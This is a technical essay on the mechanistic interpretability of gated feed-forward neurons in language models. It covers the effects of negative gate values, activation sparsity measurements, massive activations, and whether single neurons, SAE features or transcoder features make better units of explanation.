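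In gated models, the evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. In Pythia 1.4B, which has plain GELU layers, Kong et al. examined a neuron that separates similar inputs, such as "for" and "the" in context. In eight of the ten most widely separated pairs, both inputs to GELU were negative, one slightly and the other strongly. GELU maps the strongly negative input almost to zero and the other to a noticeably negative number, so the neuron can distinguish them without becoming positive. In Llama, most widely separated pairs instead have one positive and one negative gate projection. The intervention did more damage in layers with more pairs on the negative side, but Kong et al. point out that it erases the difference within exactly those pairs, which could produce the correlation by itself.

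They also did not record the linear projection. In GLUScope's terms, their intervention removes both closed-gate combinations at once, so it can't show whether the grammatical information is in one or both. One could repeat the intervention separately for positive and negative linear projections without new training.

### What closed gates add up to

Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a different effect of negative gate values, which is small for each neuron but large for the layer. It involves what they call strengthening neurons, whose output vector points partly along their linear vector. These make up between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers of their ten gated models. The definition doesn't depend on the sign convention, because reversing both vectors leaves their dot product unchanged.

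When its output vector equals its linear vector, (0, 1), the toy neuron enlarges the second coordinate if its gate is open. When the gate projection is −0.5, the gate's output is −0.19, and the neuron lowers the coordinate from 3 to 2.43. If the coordinate is −3, the same gate output raises it to −2.43. A closed strengthening neuron therefore shrinks the component it reads, whether positive or negative, by a fraction that depends on the gate.

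Because most gates are closed, these reductions add up. Averaged over directions, a feed-forward layer in these models reduces the component of its input along a direction by 15% to 46%. The effect varies a lot between directions, and the layer amplifies between a fifth and a third of them.

The sum explains why adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions to the residual stream, as Patrawala and colleagues reported in 2025. They suggested that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's contribution from the input to a feed-forward layer and measured how the output changed. Closed strengthening neurons accounted for between 71% and 140% of the reduction in that contribution. The figure can exceed 100% because open neurons offset some of the reduction. The feed-forward layer reduced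 the previous layer's contribution no more than it reduced a contribution the previous layer had made at a different token in the text. This looks like general shrinkage, although it doesn't rule out the removal of particular features.

It also changes how to interpret Gerstner and Schütze's conditional enrichment class, the neurons whose output vectors resemble their linear vectors but not their gate vectors. Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between the linear–output cosine and how often the gate is open. So the neurons that look most like enrichment in the weights usually have closed gates, and they weaken what they read more often than they strengthen it. Oh and colleagues make a similar point about the direction a neuron effectively reads. That direction includes the gate's output as a factor, so its average over text can point against the linear vector if the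 gate is usually closed.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan then trained models without the negative side of the gate function. They started from Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it on another 249 million tokens, gradually reducing the gate's negative outputs to zero, while a control received the same training with an unchanged gate. The cancellation disappeared in the modified model and persisted in the control. The modified model had a higher loss, 2.888 against 2.723, although the gap was still narrowing. A single run with Llama-3.2-1B gave the same result, with an increase of 0.341 in loss.

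Small models trained from scratch had no such penalty. With 51 million parameters and 1 billion training tokens, the average loss over two runs was 3.439 without the negative side and 3.441 with it. The negative side could still help slightly, since these runs could not detect differences below about 0.01 and Shazeer's ReGLU and SwiGLU models differed by only 0.009. Versions of Llama-2-7B that other groups had converted to ReLU also remained usable language models, with about a tenth of the original shrinkage.

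It therefore seems wrong to treat Swish as ReLU when explaining a model trained with Swish, because the model has learned to use the negative values. However, the results from the small models suggest that a model trained without these values can learn about as well.

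## How many gated neurons are active at once?

If closed gates still affect the output, a gated layer might use nearly all of its neurons at every token. That would fit poorly with the key-value reading, because a lookup should draw on only the few entries that match the query. A layer that adds up thousands of values at once looks more like an ordinary matrix multiplication than a memory. Researchers call a layer sparse if most of its neurons are inactive at any given token. Inactive neurons are easy to identify with ReLU, but with Swish the answer depends on how "inactive" is defined.

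### Zero, small and removable

With ReLU, one can count the zeros. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that they make up around 95% of activations in older ReLU models. Much of this sparsity develops during training. With random weights, a projection is as likely to be positive as negative, so about half of the activations are zero. *BitSparse* (2026) finds that the share of zeros rises from about 50% to 82% during training in a 162-million-parameter model that uses squared ReLU, max(0, z)². The share averages 92.7% in Nemotron-H-8B, a larger model with the same activation function.

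Swish is zero only when its input is exactly zero, so a SwiGLU layer has practically no activations that are exactly zero. Instead of counting zeros, one can measure the share of activations whose absolute value is below some cutoff, or the share that one can set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse. The second measure is more informative because small activations can add up. For example, 10,000 neurons with activations of 0.01 and identical output vectors together contribute as much as one such neuron with an activation of 100.

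Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, define "critical sparsity" as the largest share of a layer's values that can be set to zero while the model loses at most 1% of its original accuracy. At each token, they keep the layer's largest values until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. They try different values of p to find the critical sparsity.

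Any such measure also depends on which number one cuts. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only one may stay.

| Neuron | Gate output | Linear projection | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

A cutoff of 1 on the gate output keeps B and removes A, which has 93% of the total activation. The same cutoff on the activation keeps A. The activation can still be a misleading measure because it leaves out the length of the output vector. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge this problem but find that a cutoff based only on activation size works well in practice.

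### Where to make the cut

Most of this research comes from engineers who want faster models. When a model generates text for a single user, it spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can skip the weights of any neuron it won't use. This favours signals available early in the calculation, so a method's choice of signal doesn't necessarily reflect a view of what the key is, though each choice fits some views better than others.

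In *CATS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) set a neuron's gate output to zero when its size falls below a cutoff. They choose each layer's cutoff by recording the size of its gate outputs on 500 samples of text and finding the value that a given percentage fall below. They compare the gate to the router in a mixture-of-experts model and each neuron's linear and output vectors to a tiny expert, which is close to the view that the gate is the key.

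The cutoff applies to the absolute value, though, so it can keep a neuron whose gate is closed. A cutoff of about 0.15 removes 70% of neurons, those whose gate projections lie between about −0.37 and 0.27 or below −2.9. It keeps those between −2.9 and −0.37, while replacing Swish with ReLU would remove every neuron with a negative gate projection. The table gives each approach's average accuracy (in percent) over eight tasks, without retraining.

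| Model | Unmodified | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed | ReLU instead of Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.9 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 43.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.9 | 64.3 | 61.4 | 47.6 | 35.3 |

Both models still perform fairly well without 70% of their gate outputs, but replacing the gate activation with ReLU ruins their performance. This fits Kong et al.'s finding that moderately negative gate values matter, although ReLU also changes small positive values.

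Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023) therefore introduced the approach of replacing Swish with ReLU and retraining the model. This produces a ReGLU model, in which half of the neurons would be active if gate projections were symmetric around zero. *Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that 33% are active in a converted Llama-2-7B. It reports 40% sparsity (60% active) for the original model, but that figure must depend on a cutoff, since the original has almost no exact zeros.

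Song and colleagues noticed that many of the linear projections in the converted model were still negative, so they put ReLU on both branches:

max(0, g·x) · max(0, u·x)

With this change, a neuron is active exactly when both projections are positive. The toy neuron gives 6 on (2, 3) and zero for the other three sign combinations. Activations can no longer be negative, so a neuron can add its output vector but never subtract it, and the sign of the linear vector is no longer arbitrary. If the two projections were independent and symmetric around zero, a quarter of the neurons would be active, but in a converted Mistral-7B only about 10% are.

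That conversion took 150 billion tokens of further training. The converted model averaged 63.7 over six benchmarks, compared with 61.6 for the original, but most of the gain came from a maths benchmark, GSM8K, and the new training data included maths. Scores fell by about 1 point on HellaSwag and about 3 points on WinoGrande.

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues' method, TEAL, instead removes small entries from the vector that enters each weight matrix. These entries are the neurons' activations before the down projection, and coordinates of the normalised residual stream before the gate and linear projections. Removing some of the coordinates simplifies the query, but the layer still compares every neuron with what remains, so this part of the method does not select keys. Without retraining, TEAL raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 5.87 to 6.21 with 40% sparsity across the model and to 9.06 with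 65%.

They also found that the activations before the down projection roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal distribution. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate that the largest 30% of values in a Laplace distribution account for 87.9% of the sum of the squared values. In a normal distribution they account for 78%.

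The product of two independent normal variables is even more concentrated than this, with about 93% in the largest 30%. A Laplace-shaped distribution of activations is therefore no sparser than expected from multiplying two unrelated projections, so the concentration is not by itself a sign of selective retrieval.

### Measurements on current models

Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity in 13 pretrained Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models without retraining them. The table shows what share of values some of these models could lose, depending on which number the cut is based on. The last column converts the activation result into the approximate number of neurons that must remain in each layer.

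| Model | Neurons per layer | Removable by activation | Removable by gate output | Removable by linear projection | Neurons still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 22.8% | 33.0% | 3,440 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 39.7% | 4,240 |
| Gemma3-12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 4,690 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 5,570 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 6,900 |
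| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 9,490 |

Cutting neurons by activation works best in all 13 models, as expected, because the activation multiplies the output vector. The models still need between 26% and 56% of their neurons at a typical token. Szatkowski and colleagues emphasise that larger models tend to be sparser. In Gemma 3, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. If each neuron is a memory, the largest model combines more than 5,000 memories per layer at each token.

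These counts are probably too high, because Szatkowski and colleagues used one rule for every layer, and a rule adapted to each layer might remove more. The counts also depend on how much loss of performance is tolerated. Liu, Chen and colleagues kept only the 30% of neurons with the largest activations and found that perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. A 3% rise adds only about 0.03 to the loss, but that is roughly 70% of the gap between plain ReLU and SwiGLU in Shazeer's longer runs.

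They also compared selecting neurons by the gate with selecting them by the linear projection, which Cheon and Kang had proposed in 2025 as COUNTDOWN. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks when only 25% of the neurons are kept.

| Model | Unmodified | Selected by gate output | Selected by linear projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 49.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.9 | 57.0 | 62.6 |
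| Mistral-7B | 71.1 | 46.7 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.1 | 44.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 77.9 | 62.8 | 73.2 |

The linear projection did better in all ten models and at all three sparsity levels tested. The loss for Mistral-7B with the gate is much larger than Lee and colleagues reported at 70%, perhaps because these benchmarks are harder.

This counts against the view that the gate is the key. If the gate determined which values are retrieved, its output should identify the neurons that matter, but it often misses neurons like A, which have a barely open gate and a large linear projection. The linear projection isn't necessarily the key either, because its size partly reflects the arbitrary scale of each neuron's linear vector and doesn't show whether the gate is open. The full activation's advantage over both branches fits the joint test better, although ranking neurons by activation size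 doesn't require both projections to be positive.

### Very large activations

Gated models also contain a few values thousands of times larger than the rest. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) distinguishes extreme entries in the residual stream from extreme inputs to a weight matrix, such as the neuron activations entering the down projection. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer, so an extreme entry there does not necessarily produce extreme activations in the next layer.

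Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the extreme entries in the residual streams of Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers, usually feed-forward layers, write these entries into a few coordinates at a few tokens. The values stay in the residual stream until a few late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In every model they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered this process when placed first in a text.

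The multiplication helps to explain how a single layer can write such large values. At these tokens, Swish changes the gate projections very little, so each neuron acts almost like a bilinear one. The neurons responsible have nearly parallel gate and linear vectors, which means their activations grow with the square of a single dot product. They also have unusually large entries in their output vectors. For each affected coordinate of the output, the quadratic form has one eigenvalue λ that far exceeds the others. If e is its eigenvector, with length 1, then

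output ≈ λ(e·x)² = λ · d · cos²θ

where θ is the angle between x and e, and d is the number of dimensions, which is also the squared length of the normalised input. In Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096. An input that points exactly along e therefore gives 4,096λ, while one in a random direction gives about λ on average. In a plain neuron with key e, the corresponding dot products would be 64 and about 1 in size. Squaring turns a ratio of 64 into one of 4,096.

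Here the quadratic form describes an ordinary SwiGLU model well, because the gates that matter are wide open. The affected coordinates also have nearly the same eigenvector, which explains why they become extreme together.

In at least one model, a single input coordinate can trigger extreme outputs. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that fed random vectors into the layer that produces them. Moving a vector's largest entry to coordinate 894 produced extreme outputs, but moving it to other coordinates, such as 0 or 1,742, did not.

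None of this requires gated layers. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward layers and measured the largest value in each.

| Feed-forward layer | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Plain GELU | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer | 688 | 12.5 |
| None, with extra attention layers instead | 637 | 10.8 |

A plain GELU layer produces values nearly as extreme as SwiGLU's, so they can arise without multiplying two projections. Training settings can matter more, since turning off weight decay raised the SwiGLU figure to 12,275. *PowLU* (2026), however, attributes outliers during pre-training to SwiGLU's quadratic growth. It proposes a replacement that limits this growth and reports fewer sudden jumps in the loss, with competitive results.

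Extreme values can distort measures of sparsity. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1,000 and 10,000 others have activations of 0.1. The first neuron accounts for half of the total, so Szatkowski and colleagues' rule with p = 0.5 would keep only that neuron. Without it, the rule would keep 5,000 of the others. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that extreme values explain some unusually high sparsity figures for the gates of Gemma3-27B.

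By such measures, a layer that writes an extreme value is about as sparse as a layer can be, but the few neurons it relies on don't retrieve anything specific to the input. After normalisation, the affected tokens have almost identical vectors, whatever words they represent. Sun and colleagues describe these vectors as "implicit parameters" of the model.

### Does retraining reveal the original model's sparsity?

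Converted models can work with far fewer active neurons than ordinary ones. Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, provide the best evidence that the original models still needed some of the others. They kept Swish but let only the neurons with the largest gate outputs contribute, then retrained all of the model's weights under that restriction. For comparison, they did the same but used the linear projection to select the neurons.

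In the original Llama-3.2-3B, with 15% of neurons kept, selecting them by the gate scored 9.8 points lower than selecting them by the linear projection. After 10 billion tokens of training, selecting by the gate scored 1.5 points higher. With 25% kept, the gate scored 12.9 points lower before training, and the two methods were level afterward. In Qwen3.5-4B, the gate also scored slightly higher after training. The better branch for selecting neurons therefore depends on the training, and results from a retrained model can't show which branch did the selecting before retraining.

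Yin and Li suggest that the linear projection is the worse selector after training because it would have to both rank the neurons and supply their values. Zhong and colleagues propose that SwiGLU splits these roles, with the gate selecting neurons and the linear projection supplying their values. The result shows that a SwiGLU gate can learn its part of this split, but the training procedure favours that outcome because a neuron that the gate leaves out receives no training signal at that token.

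The retrained models performed well on multiple-choice tasks. After 30 billion tokens of training, models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored at most 2.7 points below the originals when they kept 15% of neurons, and at most 1.7 points below when they kept 25%. Results were less favourable for perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose from 6.2 to 7.9 in the largest model with 25% of neurons kept, and by similar proportions in the others. The extra training also complicates the comparison. The smallest model's score on ARC-Easy rose from 60.4 to 67.4 despite the restriction, so a fair control would be an unrestricted model with the same additional training.

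The retrained models also do worse when more neurons contribute than during training. Those extra neurons worked as part of the original model, but after retraining their contributions hurt performance overall. This suggests that retraining probably did more than remove neurons that were already idle.

Song and colleagues' results with small models support the same conclusion. They trained two 300-million-parameter models from scratch, one with SwiGLU and one with ReLU on both branches, then kept only the largest activations.

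| Share of neurons kept | Perplexity with SwiGLU | Perplexity with ReLU on both branches |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.48 | 28.45 |
| 50% | 28.62 | 28.45 |
| 20% | 36.28 | 28.45 |
| 10% | 112.36 | 29.19 |

The two models predict text equally well, but removing 80% of the neurons at each token has no effect on one and makes the other much worse. The number of active neurons therefore depends on the architecture and training, and the success of a sparse model does not show that a SwiGLU model of equal quality is also sparse.

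A more direct test would be to run an original model and its retrained version on the same text and compare which neurons contribute most at each token. If the two sets largely overlap, retraining has probably concentrated the computation further in neurons that already contributed most in the original model. If they overlap little more than expected by chance, the sparse model has learned a new way to distribute computation across its neurons.

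## Are single gated neurons a good unit of explanation?

At a typical token, Llama-3.1-8B needs about half of the neurons in each layer, too many to examine one by one. Explaining a model neuron by neuron could still work if each behaviour depended on only a few neurons and each of those had a meaning a person could state. Many researchers doubt the second condition because superposition would make single neurons polysemantic (responsive to unrelated things).

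The usual remedy is to train a second network, such as an SAE, and study its features instead. Like an SAE, a transcoder has only a few features active at a time, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Both take extra training and reproduce the original only approximately. Two recent studies argue that gated neurons are about as good a unit of explanation as the features of these trained networks.

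### Neurons and SAE features on the same tests

Ye and colleagues compared neurons, SAE features and transcoder features on SAEBench, a collection of automatic tests designed for SAEs. They used five models and focused on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested keeping only the ten neuron activations with the largest absolute values at each token and setting the rest to zero. An activation is the product of the two branches and counts as active only if it is positive, so a negative activation can take one of the ten places and still count as inactive.

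The table gives the results for Llama. The last column is for neurons with random weights.

| Measure | SAE | All neurons | Ten neurons per token | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.594 | 1.000 | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Sparse probing | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Automatic description | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
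| Removing a spurious cue | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept by training a simple classifier on the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. Neurons and SAE features score almost the same, which seems to support the claim that they are about equally interpretable.

The random baseline of 0.837 removes most of that support. Training raises the neurons' score by only 0.039, and the version with ten neurons scores slightly below random. The paper describes the baseline both as a random model and as random feed-forward layers, but in either case its score can't come from anything the neurons learned. A random matrix preserves much of the information in its input, which a classifier can use. Ye and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing model size, that probes on a random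 network can pick up unintended signals. The near-tie between 0.876 and 0.879 is therefore weak evidence about whether single neurons represent these concepts.

The baseline also weakens the neurons' apparent advantage on absorption, which measures how much a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, is split among several features. Neurons score a perfect 0.000, but random neurons score 0.002.

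Automatic description is a better test, because trained neurons score clearly higher than random ones. A language model describes a feature from example texts, then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate it. According to Ye and colleagues, exactly two of the 14 do, so answering "inactive" every time would score 0.857, more than any method in the table. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how good the descriptions are.

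On this test the SAE beats the full set of neurons by 0.066 but the ten-neuron version by only 0.010, so strong activations are evidently easier to describe than weak ones. But the ten neurons explain only 24% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 59% for the SAE. In Gemma the neurons explain 16% and the SAE 70%, although the Gemma SAE has roughly 100 features active at a time. Neither set of neurons is both complete and nearly as easy to describe as the SAE features.

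The last row measures whether deleting 20 features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. The SAE does much better than neurons, which do no better than random. Ye and colleagues give this result little weight because it varies greatly with the number of features deleted. They put more trust in RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing the others. Edits to neurons and to SAE features both changed the intended attribute less than 1% of the time. Edits this weak would be expected to leave the other attributes intact, and they did so at least 95% of the time.

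### Reading the features by hand

One author also examined 50 randomly chosen features of each kind from the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, without knowing which kind each feature was. For each feature, the author read the ten texts that activated it most and decided whether they shared a surface pattern, such as a particular word, or a broader concept.

| Source | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
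|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten neurons per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The samples are too small to distinguish the results for neurons from those for the SAE. Both did poorly, with about 70% of the features in each group showing no clear pattern. The transcoder did noticeably better, mainly because it had more features for surface patterns.

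Similar interpretability could mean that neurons and transcoder features are the same features, so Ye and colleagues compared their output vectors. Only 527 of the layer's 9,216 neurons (5.7%) matched a transcoder feature with a cosine above 0.9, while 41% of neurons and 66% of transcoder features had no match above 0.3. Some of the unmatched transcoder features still represented recognisable concepts. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder either split neurons into simpler parts or produced features that the layer doesn't have, but they can't tell which.

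The count probably misses some matches. A transcoder feature's activation can't be negative, so it takes two features to copy both the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron with output vector v. The feature that copies the negative activations has a cosine of −1 with v, so searching only for the highest positive cosine won't find it.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Another way to judge a unit of explanation is to count how many such units a behaviour depends on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. In their simplest task, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In the harder tasks, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured how much higher the model scores the correct verb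 form than the incorrect one.

They looked for a small circuit, a set of neurons that can account for this difference. They ranked neurons by estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-ranked. Then, on 40 new pairs, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average over a dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the original difference that remains, measured from a baseline in which every neuron is at its average. They also tried replacing only the circuit's neurons, which should remove the difference if the circuit is complete.

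About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each token position where it was used. Circuits made of SAE features were about the same size. Circuits made of coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs had to be about 100 times larger, even when ranked by the same method. Earlier studies had used these coordinates as the "neurons" to compare with SAEs, which made neurons look worse than they are. The model applies its nonlinearity and its multiplication to each hidden unit separately, which gives hidden units a special status that output coordinates lack. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

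This is consistent with the finding that Llama-3.1-8B needs thousands of neurons per layer. The neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, so they can still contribute what every sentence in the dataset requires. The circuit only has to account for what distinguishes singular from plural. The attention layers also work normally. When Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to zero instead, neurons remained the sparsest of the units compared.

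A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily.

Gated layers may let a model hold more features without losing sparsity, though this is speculative. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) offers some support from artificial data. The inputs fall into clusters, and a different direction predicts the answer in each cluster. Neurons trained on this data specialised in particular clusters, and ReGLU and SwiGLU networks needed fewer examples than ReLU and GELU networks. However, the data were designed to have separate clusters, and it is unclear how closely language resembles them.

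### Sharing credit between the branches

To rank the neurons, Arora and colleagues had to estimate how much each one contributes to the final scores through all the later layers. Their method works backwards from the scores and divides the credit at each step. They call it RelP, a name they took from Jafari and colleagues, who developed it at the same time. At a gated neuron, RelP needs a rule for dividing credit between the two projections.

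With z for the gate projection and y for the linear projection, as before, the activation is σ(z)·z·y. RelP first freezes the sigmoid, treating σ(z) as a constant s with the value it has on the current input. The activation becomes s·z·y, the product of a bilinear neuron multiplied by a constant. Its gradient is

s·y·g + s·z·u

Multiplying a gradient by the input normally gives each input coordinate's contribution. Here the total is

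s·y·(g·x) + s·z·(u·x) = 2·s·z·y

which is twice the activation, because each branch receives credit for the whole product. RelP therefore halves the gradient, a step known as the half rule. Without it, credit would double at every gated layer, and a path through ten of them would count 1,024 times over. RelP also freezes the attention weights and the scale factors in normalisation, which makes those parts linear.

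For the toy neuron on (2, 3), s is 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. The half rule assigns 2.64 to each projection. It splits the activation equally on every input because the two terms in the total are always equal, so RelP can't be used to decide whether the gate or the linear projection is the key.

An equal split is reasonable for a single input, since removing either factor would make the product zero. It is harder to defend when comparing two inputs. Between (2, −3) and (2, 3), the toy neuron's activation changes by 10.57, entirely because of the linear projection. The paired version of RelP multiplies the change in the second coordinate, 6, by the halved gradient, 0.88, and gets 5.28, only half of the change in activation. Vicidomini's formula for the difference between two activations would attribute all 10.57 to the linear projection. If only one branch changes at each of several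 gated layers, RelP halves the credit each time, so it could underestimate the contribution of neurons early in the model.

Freezing the sigmoid also makes RelP get the direction of small changes wrong for some closed gates. Below a gate projection of about −1.28, raising the projection slightly makes Swish more negative, but RelP treats Swish as a straight line rising through zero. RelP divides up an existing activation, which is different from predicting what a small change would do.

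These assumptions do not undermine the main result, because Arora and colleagues tested the chosen neurons in the original model, with its real gates. A poor rule for sharing credit would select less useful neurons and give larger circuits, but it couldn't make an unfaithful circuit look faithful. RelP selected better neurons than integrated gradients, a standard alternative that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. One could test the equal split by giving one branch more credit and checking whether the circuits shrink.

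### From Dallas to Austin

The subject-verb agreement results show that a few neurons can control an output, but not that the neurons have clear meanings. Arora and colleagues therefore also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Lindsey and colleagues had previously found intermediate steps for this task, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, in a different model. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers.

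For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 whose descriptions in Choi and colleagues' collection were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. These groups matched the steps that Lindsey and colleagues had found. They represent the city of Dallas, the state of Texas, the idea of a state, the idea of a capital, a tendency to answer with a capital, and a tendency to answer "Austin".

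They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model answer with the capital of another state. Changing the "state" neurons did not change the top answer, so a convincing description of a group does not guarantee that the group has a noticeable effect.

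Scaling the activation of one neuron, 23.8079, had a consistent effect across 50 questions and could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is good evidence that a single gated neuron can have an identifiable function. It is less representative of the circuit as a whole, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions and left the other 234 unexplained.

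The neuron's activation on these questions is negative, as it is for 13 of the 23 neurons. Under Ye and colleagues' definition, all 13 would count as inactive, so their benchmark may underestimate gated neurons.

### Causes with several meanings

A neuron can matter for a task without having only one meaning. Neuron 19.725 is among the most influential in Arora and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". According to its automatic descriptions, its positive activations concern production processes in the chemical industry, while its negative ones occur on French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va". The negative activations plausibly matter for verb agreement, but the neuron's influence on the task doesn't explain the positive ones.

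*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* systematically treats the two sides as separate units, which solves this particular problem. When the gate is wide open, the neuron is nearly bilinear, and its positive side responds most to inputs along g + u and its negative side to inputs along g − u. For the toy neuron, these are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the directions of its eigenvectors. Each side then has one direction that it reads and one that it writes, like a plain neuron.

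A single side can still have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits descriptions of a neuron's activating texts into separate ideas and groups the similar ones. For neuron 5.2941 of Llama-3.1-8B, the ideas form several well-separated clusters. This result covers only one neuron and depends on a language model's descriptions, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds a similar problem more broadly in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Neurons there are about as consistent as transcoder features on each side's strongest activations, but they become noticeably less consistent when the examples come from the whole range of activations.

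Choi and colleagues warn that their descriptions may miss weaker activations. Arora and colleagues used those descriptions to interpret circuits, so the warning applies to those circuits too. A neuron may influence an answer through a moderate activation whose meaning has little to do with the examples that activate it most strongly.

### Are the SAEs good enough to be a standard?

Ye and colleagues' finding that neurons match SAEs is a good reason to require that new methods outperform neurons, as they recommend. It is a weaker reason to trust neurons, because SAEs are not known to recover a model's real features. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs produce apparently interpretable features even from transformers with random weights, and other researchers have found that simple methods steer models better than SAEs do. Most of the SAE features that Ye and colleagues examined by hand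 had no clear pattern. Arora and colleagues' result, that 200 neurons can control the choice of verb, does not depend on how good SAEs are.

Some evidence suggests that the best-supported parts of transcoders are neurons anyway. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for features whose input and output directions both closely match one side of a neuron. The table gives results for transcoders with 262,000 features at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

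| Model | Share of features that match a neuron | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Features that match neurons are a minority, but they are active so often that they account for most of what the transcoder does. This helps explain why Ye and colleagues, who counted features rather than activations, found so little overlap. They also required a closer match and ignored the negative sides of neurons. They examined a middle layer, and matches are much rarer in the first half of the model.

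The features that match neurons are also more reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders with about 256,000 features from different random starting weights, 20,400 features had close matches in both, and 12,600 of those also matched neurons. With about a million features, only 22,000 were reproducible. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 sides. Many of the other features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions in one type of transcoder, but not in another.

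This makes it less likely that the unmatched features all reflect real structure in the layer, but it doesn't show that neurons have single meanings. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the layer, and it can do that effectively by copying the layer's most active parts, whether or not they are easy to interpret.

### Where learned features still help

Transcoders do better on narrow concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested 1,500 common two-word phrases. The best neuron for each phrase separated texts with and without it almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. But almost none of these neurons had the phrase in their strongest example, compared with 75.6% of the best transcoder features. Evidently, a neuron that represents something else can still get a high probing score, as the random baseline also showed. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B,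 matched the phrase 20.1% of the time, perhaps because such models have many more neurons.

Learned features can also combine neurons usefully. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in one layer, each with several meanings. The transcoder has features that mix two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. The concept seems to be represented by a small group of neurons rather than by any single one. Facts can be spread much more widely, as in the constructed layers that store far more facts than they have neurons.

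The drawback of learned features is that they fail to reproduce part of the layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains that a circuit built from cross-layer transcoders needs an error node at every layer and token position to supply the missing part. Nobody can interpret these nodes feature by feature, and some of the model's reasoning may pass through them. A neuron circuit has no such nodes, because the neurons it leaves out can still be inspected.

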